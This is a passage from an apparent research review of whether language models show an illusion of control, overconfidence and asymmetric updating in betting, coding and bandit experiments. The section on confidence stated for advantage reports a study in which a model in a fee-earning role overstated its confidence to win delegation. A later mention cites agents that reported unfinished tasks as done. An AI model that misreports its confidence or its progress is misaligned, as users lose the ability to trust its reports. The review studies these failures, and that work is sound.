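The most direct way to vary control is to let the model pick an option in some games and assign it one in others. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no study that does this with language models and compares their wagers, although one may exist elsewhere.

An experimenter can also vary who acts, so that the model pulls the lever in one version of the prompt and someone else pulls it in the other. These versions differ in more than control, because "someone else" suggests a person, and a model may have learned to be modest about itself or generous about people. Making the other player a copy of the same model would remove some of this difference.

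Skill cues are another way to vary control. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* adds Langer's cues one at a time to its business scenario, where they could actually improve the chance of success. A lottery would be a cleaner test, because knowing the tickets well doesn't improve the chance of winning. The model also gives only a probability in the existing test, so the results can't show whether it would bet on its answer.

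Lee and colleagues varied how much freedom models had over their stakes. In their matched-cap control, models either had to bet the maximum every round or could bet any amount up to it. On average, they still went bankrupt more often when they could choose. The researchers then gave LLaMA-3.1-8B more freedom in four steps. In the first, it had to bet $70 every round. In the second, it picked a stake once and kept it. In the third, it could change its stake every round, and the fourth also raised the limit to the whole $100 balance.

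Choosing the stake gives a model real control over the money at risk, so these comparisons don't measure an illusion of control. They also match the largest possible bet but not the actual bets. A stricter comparison would record the stakes a model chooses in one game and impose them in another with the same draws, so that the model decides only when to stop.

In some games, Lee and colleagues also told models to set themselves a target balance. This too gives a model more control over the game, but a target can justify large bets even when the player knows the odds, as it did for the player who needed $300. Larger bets after a model sets a target are evidence of overconfidence only if its estimated chance of winning also rises.

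### A test that would separate these explanations

Suppose a model starts with $100 and faces three boxes, each with a 40% chance of paying three times the stake. It plays four versions of this game, picking its own box in two and getting a random box in the other two. Only one prompt in each pair includes the 40% figure.

All four prompts should make clear that the boxes have equal chances. Otherwise, a model could reasonably treat the boxes as different and its own pick as better than a random one. The range of allowed bets should also be the same in every prompt, say $0 to $50.

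A small illusion of control is easier to see when the true chance of winning is 40% than when it is 30%, as on the original slot machine. In Klusowski and colleagues' experiments with two, three and four boxes, the largest gap between choosers and non-choosers was 3.5 percentage points. On the original machine, a gap of that size would raise a model's estimate from 30% to 33.5%, and its Kelly stake from zero to 0.25% of its balance. With a true chance of 40%, the same gap would raise the Kelly stake from 10% to about 15%.

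The model states its estimate of each box's chance of winning before it bets. Unlike a person, it can play the same game twice without remembering the first time, so the experimenter can ask for these estimates before the model has a box in one run and after it has one in another. The earlier estimates would show whether it already favoured any boxes. Stating a number may itself change the bet, so the program should leave the question out of half the games.

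Other differences between the versions should also be removed. A model that is given a box should still have to type its label, so that it takes the same steps as when it picks one. As a similar control, Salem-Garcia and colleagues had people press the button the computer had selected. The labels and their order should change at random from game to game. Because neither the box nor the bet affects the odds, the program can use the same prepared list of wins and losses for all four versions, so that no version has luckier draws.

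The main comparison should use one number per game, because rounds in the same game share a history and aren't independent. Lee and colleagues analysed 57,797 rounds from 3,200 games on two open-weight models, or about 18 rounds per game. If bets within a game had a correlation of 0.3, treating every round as independent would make the standard error about two and a half times too small. They avoided this error by resampling whole games.

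Averaging over rounds also gives more weight to models that keep playing. LLaMA-3.1-8B played 28 rounds on average when it could choose its stake and 9 when it couldn't. The opening bet avoids both problems, and earlier wins or losses can't influence it. Games in which the model declines to bet should count as bets of zero. In the matched-cap games with a fixed $70 stake, GPT-4o-mini bet in only 36% of games, so averaging only the games with bets would leave out most of its decisions.

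People in the 2026 wagering experiments bet 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations more on cues they had chosen. An experimenter would need roughly 250 to 360 games in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size in opening bets at the usual 5% significance threshold. Lee and colleagues ran 50 games for each combination of prompt and betting style. With 50 games per version, an experimenter could reliably detect only effects of more than half a standard deviation.

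### What the results would mean

A model with an illusion of control would behave like a person with one. Even if it had no favourite beforehand, it would rate a box it picked as more likely to win than a box it was given, and would bet more on the one it picked. This would be most striking when the prompt states the odds, because the model's ratings would contradict them.

If picking the box raises a model's estimate of its chances only when the odds are hidden, then stating the odds removes the illusion of control. The illusion would still matter for an agent whose work rarely comes with stated odds. A model that gives 50% whether or not it picked the box shows no illusion of control, though if the odds were hidden, its estimate may be a poor guess.

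A model might state 40% in every version but bet more on its own picks. It might prefer to choose, or it might be copying the 40% from the prompt and basing its bet on something else. The experimenter could then offer it a choice between picking a box with a 40% chance and taking an assigned one with a 45% chance. Taking the assigned box would be evidence against a preference strong enough to give up five percentage points, though a weaker one could still affect its bets.

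If the model states a higher chance of winning but doesn't change its bet, that would mean the illusion doesn't affect its behaviour. Larger bets on assigned boxes would suggest that the model treats the assignment as a recommendation. If the opening bets are equal and a gap develops later, the model is probably responding differently to wins and losses on its own picks, since the draws are the same.

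Finding no gap would be evidence against a large effect, but a small one could still exist, because the margin of error with 300 games per version is about 0.16 standard deviations.

### What can distort the results

A model's training data may include descriptions of the experiment used to test it. Langer's lottery is in psychology textbooks, and a model that recognises it could reproduce the textbook result or the textbook correction. The first study in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) may encourage this, because its prompts begin by telling the model that it is a participant in a decision-making study. Li and colleagues reworded their tasks and changed the payoffs to reduce the effect of memorised material.

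*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a lottery experiment to a model and reports either that most people turned down a series of bets or that most accepted them. To test for imitation directly, an experimenter could similarly give a model the invented finding that people bet less on tickets they choose themselves. If the model then bet less on tickets it chose itself, imitation would be a good explanation.

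The order of the options can also affect the answer. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* lists the gamble first in half the trials, and Li and colleagues rotated their options. In Lee and colleagues' investment game, the menu began with the riskiest gamble for the open-weight models and with the safe exit for the models accessed through company servers, so any difference between these groups could come partly from the order.

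Wording may matter more for models than for people. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (*PNAS*), Cherep (2026) reports that weak cues in how options were presented changed models' choices far more than people's, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Some recent reasoning models came closer to human levels of sensitivity, but they did so inconsistently and required substantial computation.

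In the preprint *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) report how the same kinds of nudges affected eight older models. Players chose between baskets of prizes and could pay to see parts of the contents. People chose a particular basket 51% of the time normally and 88% of the time when it was the default. When it was the default, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose it almost every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it about as often as people did. People took an early suggestion 37% of the time, and the models took it 62% to 99% of the time.

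An assigned box resembles a default, so a model's sensitivity to defaults could hide an illusion of control. The model might bet more on a box it picked because it made the choice, but also bet more on an assigned box because someone gave it that box, so that the two bets end up the same. Telling the model that the box was assigned at random should help, but the experimenter should still try several wordings.

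The language of the prompt can also affect results. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* that models predicted people's choices less accurately in Chinese than in English. However, Li and colleagues tried 19 variations of the Cambridge task on GPT-4o, including different temperatures, scores and settings, and its broad behaviour stayed the same. That result is only mildly reassuring here, because rewording can change a gap of three or four percentage points more easily than it can change a broad pattern.

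The program that extracts choices from a model's replies can make the model appear to take more risks than it does. In Lee and colleagues' investment game, many replies from the GPT models hit the length limit before the final decision, and the program then recorded the last option mentioned. Without a goal instruction, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini were recorded as choosing the riskiest gamble 45% and 36% of the time. Among replies that included a final decision, the share was about 5%.

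Models also have nothing of their own to lose. Li and colleagues paid their human participants 30 yuan on average, half of it based on their scores, while the models played for points. If real money weakens the illusion of control in people, as Filippin and Crosetto suspect, the fairer comparison is with people who don't play for money. Giving a model an account with real money wouldn't fully solve this problem, because the account's owner would bear the losses.

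No single task or questionnaire can measure risk-taking in general. Kocielnik and colleagues altered models' internal states while the models answered questions about themselves or played the balloon and card tasks. Changes based on descriptions of risk-loving or outgoing people clearly shifted the models' self-descriptions in 31 of 40 comparisons, but clearly shifted their behaviour in none of 40. Changes based on the models' own choices shifted behaviour in all 16 comparisons, but only 7% of the effect carried over from one task to the other.

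## What models say about their own chance of success

The business scenario in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) is the published test closest to Langer's idea. The prompt gives the model the role of a newly hired supervisor and includes either one of four cues, such as competition or familiarity with the activity, or no cue. The model estimates the chance of success from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and any estimate above the typical 50% success rate counts as an illusion of control.

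Twenty models each took 1,000 of these tests, spread over 200 management scenarios. Bias scores run from −1 to 1, and GPT-4o averaged 0.15. For most of its biases, the benchmark divides the difference between two answers by the larger answer. If it scores this bias the same way, with 50% as the second answer, then an answer of 60% scores 10/60, or about 0.17. A model that answered 60% nine times in ten and 50% otherwise would then average 0.15, the same as GPT-4o.

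That is a mild excess. GPT-4o scored 0.79 for survivorship bias, the tendency to draw conclusions from successes while ignoring failures. Across all twenty models, the illusion of control ranked fourteenth of the thirty biases, averaging no more than 0.24. The results are dated because newer models have long since replaced those tested, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5.

Experience could also justify an answer of 60%. If a third of supervisors know the activity well and succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 45% of the time, the overall success rate is 50%. Competition doesn't justify a higher estimate in this way. A model that raised its estimate only when it had rivals would therefore look much more like Langer's participants than one that raised it only when it had experience.

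The overall score can't show which of these happened, because it combines all five versions. It also compares every answer with 50%, so a model that always answers 60% gets a positive score without responding to the cues. Comparing each version that has a cue with the version that has none would fix this. Asking about another newly hired supervisor in the same position would also fix it, because a model that gives the other supervisor 60% too isn't overrating its own involvement.

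### Effects that aren't there

A player with an illusion of control credits her action with an effect it doesn't have. Psychologists study the more general error, seeing a cause where there is none, by showing people a series of cases. Suppose 40 of 100 patients who take a pill recover, and so do 40 of 100 who don't take it. The difference between the two recovery rates is

ΔP = P(recovery | pill) − P(recovery | no pill) = 0.40 − 0.40 = 0

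This is a null contingency, so the records are no evidence that the pill works. But someone who focuses mostly on the 40 patients who took it and got better may think it does.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 null contingencies, which are cases where the outcome is unrelated to the treatment. Each was a written list of 20 to 100 patients. The prompt usually asked the model to act as a hospital doctor testing a drug for a rare disease. The model rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (no effect) to 100 (totally effective).

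| Model | Average rating | Share of ratings at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 20.5% |

Prior knowledge can't explain much about these ratings, because the models rated invented drugs for invented diseases slightly higher, if anything. It could justify some of the ratings, since a quarter of the treatment and illness pairs were established ones, such as paracetamol and fever, and one uninformative list shouldn't make a doctor doubt that paracetamol works.

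The rating scale is a more serious problem. Its midpoint of 50 meant "quite effective", so a model that picked the middle because it was unsure would appear to have a strong illusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's median rating was exactly 50. Carro and colleagues also suspect that models avoid extreme answers, and here the correct answer was at one extreme. The study had no human participants for comparison.

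An earlier and broader version of the work, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024), gives another reason to suspect that the numerical scale affected the results. It had the same three models write news headlines for research abstracts that reported spurious correlations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the correlation into a causal claim in 17.5% of its headlines, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 28.9% and GPT-4o-mini in 35.4%. An earlier study had found a rate of 22% in press releases written by people. In free text these models exaggerated about as much as people do, and the alarming results came from tasks that required a number.

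In some human versions of the task, the participant decides whether each patient gets the drug, but Carro and colleagues gave the models only a passive role. Their results show that models can infer a cause where there isn't one, but don't show whether acting makes this error worse.

An active version would need a control. A model that gives the drug to nearly everyone will see many recoveries after treatment and few without it, and that lopsided record could mislead anyone who read it. The experimenter should therefore give the finished record to a second copy of the model that made none of the decisions. If the first copy rates the drug higher than the second does, the difference comes from having acted. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) uses this kind of pairing with people. Some experiment on a machine, and others receive the results of a matched experimenter. Six models, including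 GPT-5, also experimented, but their machine followed a real rule that they had to discover, so the study doesn't test what happens when actions have no effect.

### Estimates before a coding task

When a model writes code, its ability affects the result, so an estimate that is too high is overconfidence but not necessarily an illusion of control. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and had them attempt the tasks in separate runs.

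Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that failing a task after predicting success would be a very costly mistake.

A model can overestimate its chances on every task and still give lower estimates for the harder ones. Barkan and colleagues measured how well models do this with AUROC, the probability that a model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen task it solved than to a randomly chosen task it failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.5. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

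The reasoning models in this experiment had to estimate their chance of success with their hidden reasoning turned off, because otherwise they could have solved the task first and reported the result as a prediction. People normally use these models with reasoning on, so the models' estimates in normal use might be better or worse.

### Work contracts with a penalty

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues attached money to the models' estimates by offering each model nine coding contracts, one after another. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, so a contract with success probability p was worth an average of 2p − 1 dollars. To maximise average profit, a model should have accepted a contract whenever p was above 50%.

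The researchers chose the tasks so that each contract had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve. For most models, they drew from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each model went through all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks across nine contracts. Accepting every contract or declining every contract earned nothing on average, while a model that accepted only the contracts it could solve would have averaged 50 cents per contract.

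Every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50% from the first contract to the last, even when the model was shown its earlier failures. Some models did change how many contracts they accepted. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, although its average estimate had fallen much less. GPT-4.1 changed little, and its profit stayed around zero.

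A small drop in confidence can have such a large effect if a model's threshold for accepting a contract is higher than a 50% chance of success. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the model's estimates for ten contracts are 72, 76, 81, 82, 83, 84, 84, 86, 90 and 95%. It accepts eight of them. If it lowers every estimate by five points, it accepts only three, even though its average estimate has fallen only from 83% to 78%. A model with a threshold of 50% would have accepted all ten both times.

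A threshold above 50% is what economists would expect from someone who dislikes risk. At the threshold, accepting and declining are equally attractive. If w is the model's profit so far, u(w) is how much it values having that profit, and t is the threshold, then

t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, a threshold of 80% with no profit yet gives u(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar matters four times as much as winning one. Barkan and colleagues applied the equation at each level of profit and found that every model was always risk averse, though most were less so once they had lost more than $2.

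Accepting fewer contracts also raised profits, though the models hadn't become much better at recognising which tasks they could solve. Half the tasks were solvable, so profit per contract is

½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepts every contract earns an average of ½ × (1 − 1) = $0 per contract. If it instead accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones, it earns ½ × (0.7 − 0.4) = $0.15. The model may have been able to distinguish the tasks this well even when it accepted everything, but it earned nothing from that ability because it never declined a contract.

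However, the results would look the same if the models weren't risk averse but overstated their chances of success. For example, a model might report 80% whenever its choices reflect a belief of 50%. It would accept contracts only when it reported more than 80%, so the equation would wrongly classify it as strongly risk averse. Barkan and colleagues showed that the models kept to their thresholds quite consistently and that their choices fitted a sensible utility function, but this model would pass both checks. The prompt could also have produced these results, because it included an instruction to decline any contract on which the model wasn't confident of succeeding. A model that simply followed that instruction would have a threshold well above 50%.

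To help separate these explanations, the experimenter could offer the same model a lottery with stated odds that wins or loses $1, with instructions worded like those for the contracts. If the model accepts the lottery at a 55% chance of winning but accepts contracts only when it estimates its chance of success at 80%, it is discounting its own estimates. If it accepts either one only at 80%, it is risk averse or following the instructions, and removing the advice to decline would show which.

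### Estimates while the work is under way

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents' estimates improve as they work through a task and learn more about it. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a fault in an existing software project. The agent could use its tools up to 70 times and had to estimate its chance of success after each use. The researchers told it in the prompt that giving accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task.

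All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved, but it also rose slowly on tasks they later failed. Only GPT-4o, which performed worst on the tasks, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied newer models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They asked a second agent, built on the same model as the working agent, to estimate the chance of success. The second agent could read the project's files but couldn't change them or run tests. It gave an estimate before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). The table shows the average estimates and,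 in the first column, how often each model succeeded.

| Model | Actual success | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Gemini 3 Pro overestimates its finished patches the most, predicting a 77% success rate and achieving 22%. A benchmark's tests sometimes reject good patches, which makes the measured success rate too low. But to explain Gemini's whole gap, the tests would have to be wrong about 55 of its 78 failures.

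The estimates in the middle columns fell by about the same amount whether the agent was heading for success or failure, so the drop doesn't show growing realism. By the 75% mark, Claude Opus 4.5 was too pessimistic. After the models saw the finished patch, the estimates of GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 returned to about where they had started, while Gemini 3 Pro's recovered only about a third of its drop. In one case, the reviewing agent gave a task a 45% chance of success beforehand because it saw a specific technical risk, then raised its estimate to 82% after reading a plausible patch that turned out to fail.

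The Claude models' confidence seems to move in opposite directions in these two papers, rising in Barkan and colleagues' study, which asked the agent doing the work, and falling in Kaddour and colleagues' study, which asked an onlooker. This would fit with doing the work raising a model's confidence, but the papers also used different models and tasks, and the onlooker's prompt told it to consider signs of confusion. A proper test would pause an agent midway and ask for its estimate, then ask an identical copy of the model for an estimate based on the same record, labelled as another agent's work.

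Kaddour and colleagues ran one comparison of how models rate their own work and another model's, using 25 tasks. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini 3 Pro's 51%, which the researchers interpret as a preference for its own work. Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models therefore rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's, and GPT did succeed more often across the full set of tasks. A simpler explanation than self-preference is that both models' estimates reflected the difference in quality but were too high for both sets of patches.

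### Asking the model to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues gave the ordinary reviewer a patch and asked whether it was correct. In another version, they told the reviewer to look for problems before giving an estimate. The average estimate fell from 73% to 61% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 77% to 62% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 61% to 47% for Claude Opus 4.5. All three estimates were still at least 20 percentage points too high.

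In one of the better cases, an ordinary reviewer gave a tidy one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer traced what happened to the new data, noticed that a later step would drop it, and gave the fix 25%. The fix failed. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, discusses a similar weakness in agents that reported tasks as finished when the state of the system showed they were not. People make many such checks out of habit, but the overview argues that designers need to build them into agents.

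A bug search can lower a model's estimates without finding real faults. Subtracting 12 points from every estimate would improve the calibration of any model that is 38 points too high, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which patches to trust. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by nearly the same amount on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points). A simple statistical correction to its original estimates worked better than the bug search, reducing the average gap between stated and actual success to 1 point rather than 30.

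The search seems to have helped the other two models distinguish bad patches from good ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. With only 100 tasks, neither difference is statistically significant. The search also took nearly twice as many steps and cost 52 cents per patch instead of 23.

### Confidence stated for advantage

All of this assumes that a model's stated chance of success is an honest estimate. A contractor who says "no problem" may expect problems and say it anyway to get the job.

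In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told a language model its true chance of success. The model played an agent that reports either high or low confidence in a task. A user then decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself. If she delegates it, the agent earns a fee even if it fails, but she sees the result and may trust the agent less next time.

The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it knew it would probably fail, and on 98% of the tasks where its chance was good. The experimenters supplied the probabilities, so it can't have misjudged its own ability. They also gave it the role of an agent that depends on fees, so the experiment shows that a model will misreport its confidence in that role but is weaker evidence of whether it would do so unprompted.

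Some bluffing is the rational strategy in this game. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a high report. The agent could then bluff without penalty, so it would not stay honest. In situations where the best strategy was to bluff on every hard task, the model did so 72% of the time. It seems not to have bluffed more often because it estimated that the user would accept a high report only about 68% of the time, when in fact she always would. This is nearly the opposite of an illusion of control, because the model's report determined whether the user accepted, and the model underestimated that influence.

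Arghal and colleagues then gave the model real multiple-choice maths questions without telling it the odds. The confidence it reported outside the game was already 9.6 percentage points too high on average, and inside the game it was 19.2 points too high. The model was also 28.5 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones outside the game, but only 13.9 points more confident inside it. A user can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every report, because the reports contain less information about which answers are right.

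The first of those gaps reflects mistaken confidence, or at least confidence with no stated reward for exaggerating, and the increase is due to the game's incentives. The coding experiments measured something like the first gap. A model deciding whether to take a work contract could only lose money by inflating its estimate, and the agents reviewing patches had no fee to earn. However, training may have rewarded models for sounding sure, and they may keep doing so when it gains them nothing.

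Fixed odds make these causes easier to tell apart because a model can estimate its chance of winning without judging its own ability. Suppose a model is told that a slot machine pays out 30% of the time. If it puts its chance at 45% when a user is deciding whether to let it play with her money, but at 30% when there is nobody to persuade, it has the correct odds and is exaggerating them to be allowed to play. If it answers 45% both times, but 30% when someone else picks the bet, the more likely explanation is an illusion of control.

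## How models learn from the results of their own choices

A model that isn't given a slot machine's odds has to learn them from its wins and losses. If it learns more from wins than from losses, which is called asymmetric updating, it will overestimate its chance of winning no matter how long it plays. This would be especially worrying if it happened only after an agent's own choices, because acting would then make the agent overconfident.

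### A learning rule with two rates

Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. A player has an estimate Q of what a machine pays. After each round, she compares it with the result r and corrects part of the difference:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, Q is the estimated chance of winning. With an estimate of 0.50 and a learning rate of 0.10, a win raises the estimate to 0.55 and a loss lowers it to 0.45.

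The asymmetric version has two rates, α⁺ for results that are better than she expected and α⁻ for results that are worse. Suppose α⁺ is 0.36 and α⁻ is 0.08, as researchers estimated for a language model in an experiment described below. If her estimate starts at 0.50, a win raises it to 0.68, but a loss lowers it only to 0.46. After one win, she needs four losses in a row to get back below 0.50.

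If the asymmetric player wins once and then loses four times, she estimates the win rate at 0.49. A player who started out treating every win rate as equally likely would estimate 0.29 from the same record. The asymmetric player's estimate also depends on the order of the results, and is 0.59 if the win comes after the four losses.

On a machine that wins with probability p, her average estimate settles where the expected rise equals the expected fall:

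p × α⁺ × (1 − Q) = (1 − p) × α⁻ × Q

Solving for Q gives

Q = pα⁺ / (pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻)

With equal rates, this reduces to Q = p, so her estimates are right on average. With rates of 0.36 and 0.08 and a true chance of 30%, it gives 0.108/(0.108 + 0.056), or about 0.66. Even after a thousand rounds, she still thinks on average that she wins about two times in three. The Kelly formula would have her bet about half her balance at the slot machine that pays three times the stake, when she should bet nothing.

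### The model's own choices and someone else's

The rates in this example come from *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024), in which Claude 1.2 chose between pairs of slot machines in imaginary casinos. The prompt listed earlier results but not the odds.

In the first experiment, each machine won either 25% or 75% of the time. The model visited four casinos 24 times each, and the researchers repeated this 50 times. They looked for the learning rates that best predicted its choices, assuming that it was more likely to pick the machine with the higher estimate. The best-fitting rates were 0.86 for good results and 0.08 for bad ones. People in an earlier experiment with the same design also learned more from good results than from bad ones, but the difference was smaller.

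Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Haiku and four versions of Llama 2, and all seven showed the same asymmetry. Claude 1.2 also kept showing it when they added more machines or changed the prizes. Among the Llama models, those trained on human feedback had a larger gap between the two rates, and the 70-billion-parameter models had a smaller gap than the 7-billion-parameter ones. This comparison covers only four models, so it is weak evidence about what larger systems do.

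In the second experiment, the model also saw what the other machine would have paid. It learned more from good results than bad ones on the machine it had chosen, but more from bad results than good ones on the machine it had passed over. Both tendencies favour the choice it had already made, a pattern known as confirmation bias.

The third experiment comes closest to testing control. In six casinos, Claude played 40 rounds, and the prompt also reported 40 rounds in which "someone else played". For Claude's own rounds, the fitted rates were 0.36 for good results and 0.08 for bad ones. The researchers found no clear asymmetry for the other player's rounds, where a single rate predicted Claude's choices better than two separate rates once they penalised the extra rate. People showed the same pattern in a matching experiment. Schubert and colleagues' first preprint gives nearly identical rates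 for Claude, 0.35 and 0.08, but names the model as Claude 1.3.

Changing who played also reduced what the model had at stake, because the other player's winnings didn't count towards the model's total. The other player also tried both machines equally often, while the model could concentrate on the one it preferred. A cleaner experiment would have the model play machines assigned to it and keep the winnings.

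### Belief or habit

Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process could produce these learning rates. I think a habit of repeating choices is a serious candidate. A model that tends to repeat its last choice regardless of the result will often stay with a machine after a loss. The learning rule can fit this behavior only with a low learning rate for losses, even if the model has the odds exactly right.

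A tendency to repeat choices could also explain why the asymmetry disappeared when someone else played, because the model then had no earlier choice of its own to repeat. The rules that Schubert and colleagues compared differed only in their learning rates, and none included a separate tendency to repeat.

Relabelling the same record as someone else's play would help to settle this. If the model learns more from its own wins, it should estimate a higher win rate when the record is labelled as its own. If it merely repeats itself, its estimate should be the same under either label.

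Schubert and colleagues also trained small agents from scratch to earn as much as possible in games like these. The agents used the same type of neural network as language models, but their only inputs were actions, rewards and a few facts about the current round. The agents still showed all three patterns, including the lack of asymmetry when they had no control over the choice. So a model doesn't need to have read about human optimism to behave this way.

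The trained agents also earned more than either Claude or the people, and earlier work suggests that this kind of training leads to nearly optimal play. These results make it harder to treat the fitted rates as signs of mistaken beliefs. An ideal learner weighs wins and losses equally, but gives each new result less weight as evidence builds up. After eight wins in ten rounds, a player who began with no view about the odds estimates a 75% chance of winning, and another loss lowers this only to 69%. It may be sensible for her to stay with the machine, but fitting a rule with constant learning rates to her choices could make her seem insensitive to losses.

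### When optimism pays

Some researchers argue that asymmetric updating can increase reward because the bias can make the better option easier to distinguish from the others. In simulations that Schubert and colleagues cite, optimistic updating worked best when every option had a low chance of paying out, and pessimistic updating when every option had a high chance. The table applies the formula above to the two kinds of casino in their later experiments, with rates of 0.36 and 0.08.

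| Casino | True chances of winning | Long-run estimates | True gap | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low reward | 10% and 40% | 33.3% and 75.0% | 30 points | 41.7 points |
| High reward | 60% and 90% | 87.1% and 97.6% | 30 points | 10.5 points |

In the low-reward casino, the player overrates both machines but overrates the better one more, so a few unlucky rounds are less likely to make her switch to the worse one. In the high-reward casino, the same bias makes the machines seem almost equally good.

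This is a reasonable defence of optimism for a player who has to choose one of the two machines. It doesn't help a player decide whether to play at all or how much to bet, because those decisions depend on the estimated chance of winning, not on which machine ranks higher. Even if a machine that wins 40% of the time is the best one available, a player who thinks it wins 75% of the time will bet far too much on it.

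Schubert and colleagues leave open whether models stop updating this way when it costs them money.

### Staying put after a loss

Newer models also seem slow to abandon a choice after it fails. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, had three models choose between two planets for 250 rounds. Each choice won or lost 100 coins. At first one planet won 80% of the time and the other 20%. The program then switched between these odds, their reverse and equal odds, with each phase lasting at most 16 rounds. The prompt warned that the better planet could change several times but didn't specify when.

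Each model played 200 games with the phases in a fixed order and 200 with the phases in random order. After a win, all three models repeated their choice more than 93% of the time. The ranges below cover both orders, and the human figures come from reference data.

| Player | Switched after a loss | Rounds spent on the old best planet after a reversal | Learning rate after wins | Learning rate after losses |
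|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20–27 | 0.14–0.42 | 0.03 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 21–24% | 7–10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21–24% | 7–11 | 0.18–0.20 | 0.11–0.12 |
| People | 50% | 3 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 often missed a change in the odds entirely because it stayed with the old planet longer than a phase could last. It won only 84 of 250 rounds when the phases came in a fixed order, whereas picking at random would have won 125.

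Switching less often than people isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Suppose a player is 90% sure that she is on the planet that wins 80% of the time. If we ignore the equal-odds phase and the chance that the odds have just changed, one loss should lower her confidence to 69%, so she should stay. A second loss should lower it to 36%, so she should leave. When the order was random, Gemini-3-Flash switched after a loss less than half as often as people did, but it won 136 rounds on average, almost the same as their 137.

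These results also show how much the learning rates depend on the rule that researchers fit. In the table, Gemini appears to learn about equally from wins and losses. When Wang and colleagues allowed each result to change the estimate for the other planet as well, Gemini's rates became 0.37–0.38 after wins and 0.14–0.15 after losses, so the same choices looked optimistic. Wang and colleagues warn against treating such rates as literal psychological constants. The same warning applies to the 0.66 in the worked example, an estimate that no model stated.

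Sticking with a choice does less harm when the odds are fixed, but it can still lead a model to favour an option that is no better than the alternative. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), from the same group, covers games in which the two options were equally good. The models' estimated learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22, and the models almost always picked whichever option was slightly ahead, so early luck turned into a lasting preference. This does no harm when the options are identical, unless the model also bets more on its favourite.

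Models can change course after one bad result if that result is conclusive. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a task with hidden rules that could suddenly reverse. Accuracy fell to nearly zero right after a reversal, then recovered after one piece of negative feedback to about 80% for models and over 90% for people, at least in sessions where they had worked out the task's structure. A loss gives much less reason to switch when the gamble fails 20% of the time anyway.

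Not all studies have found that models stick with losing choices. *Reflection-Bench* (2024) found that most models tended to repeat a choice after a win and switch after a loss, although the weakest models failed to adapt when the odds reversed.

### Following the last result

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) found that models reacted strongly to losses, then seemed to forget them. The study compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 110 people in games of 100 rounds. Players didn't know the odds, but after every round they saw what both options had paid.

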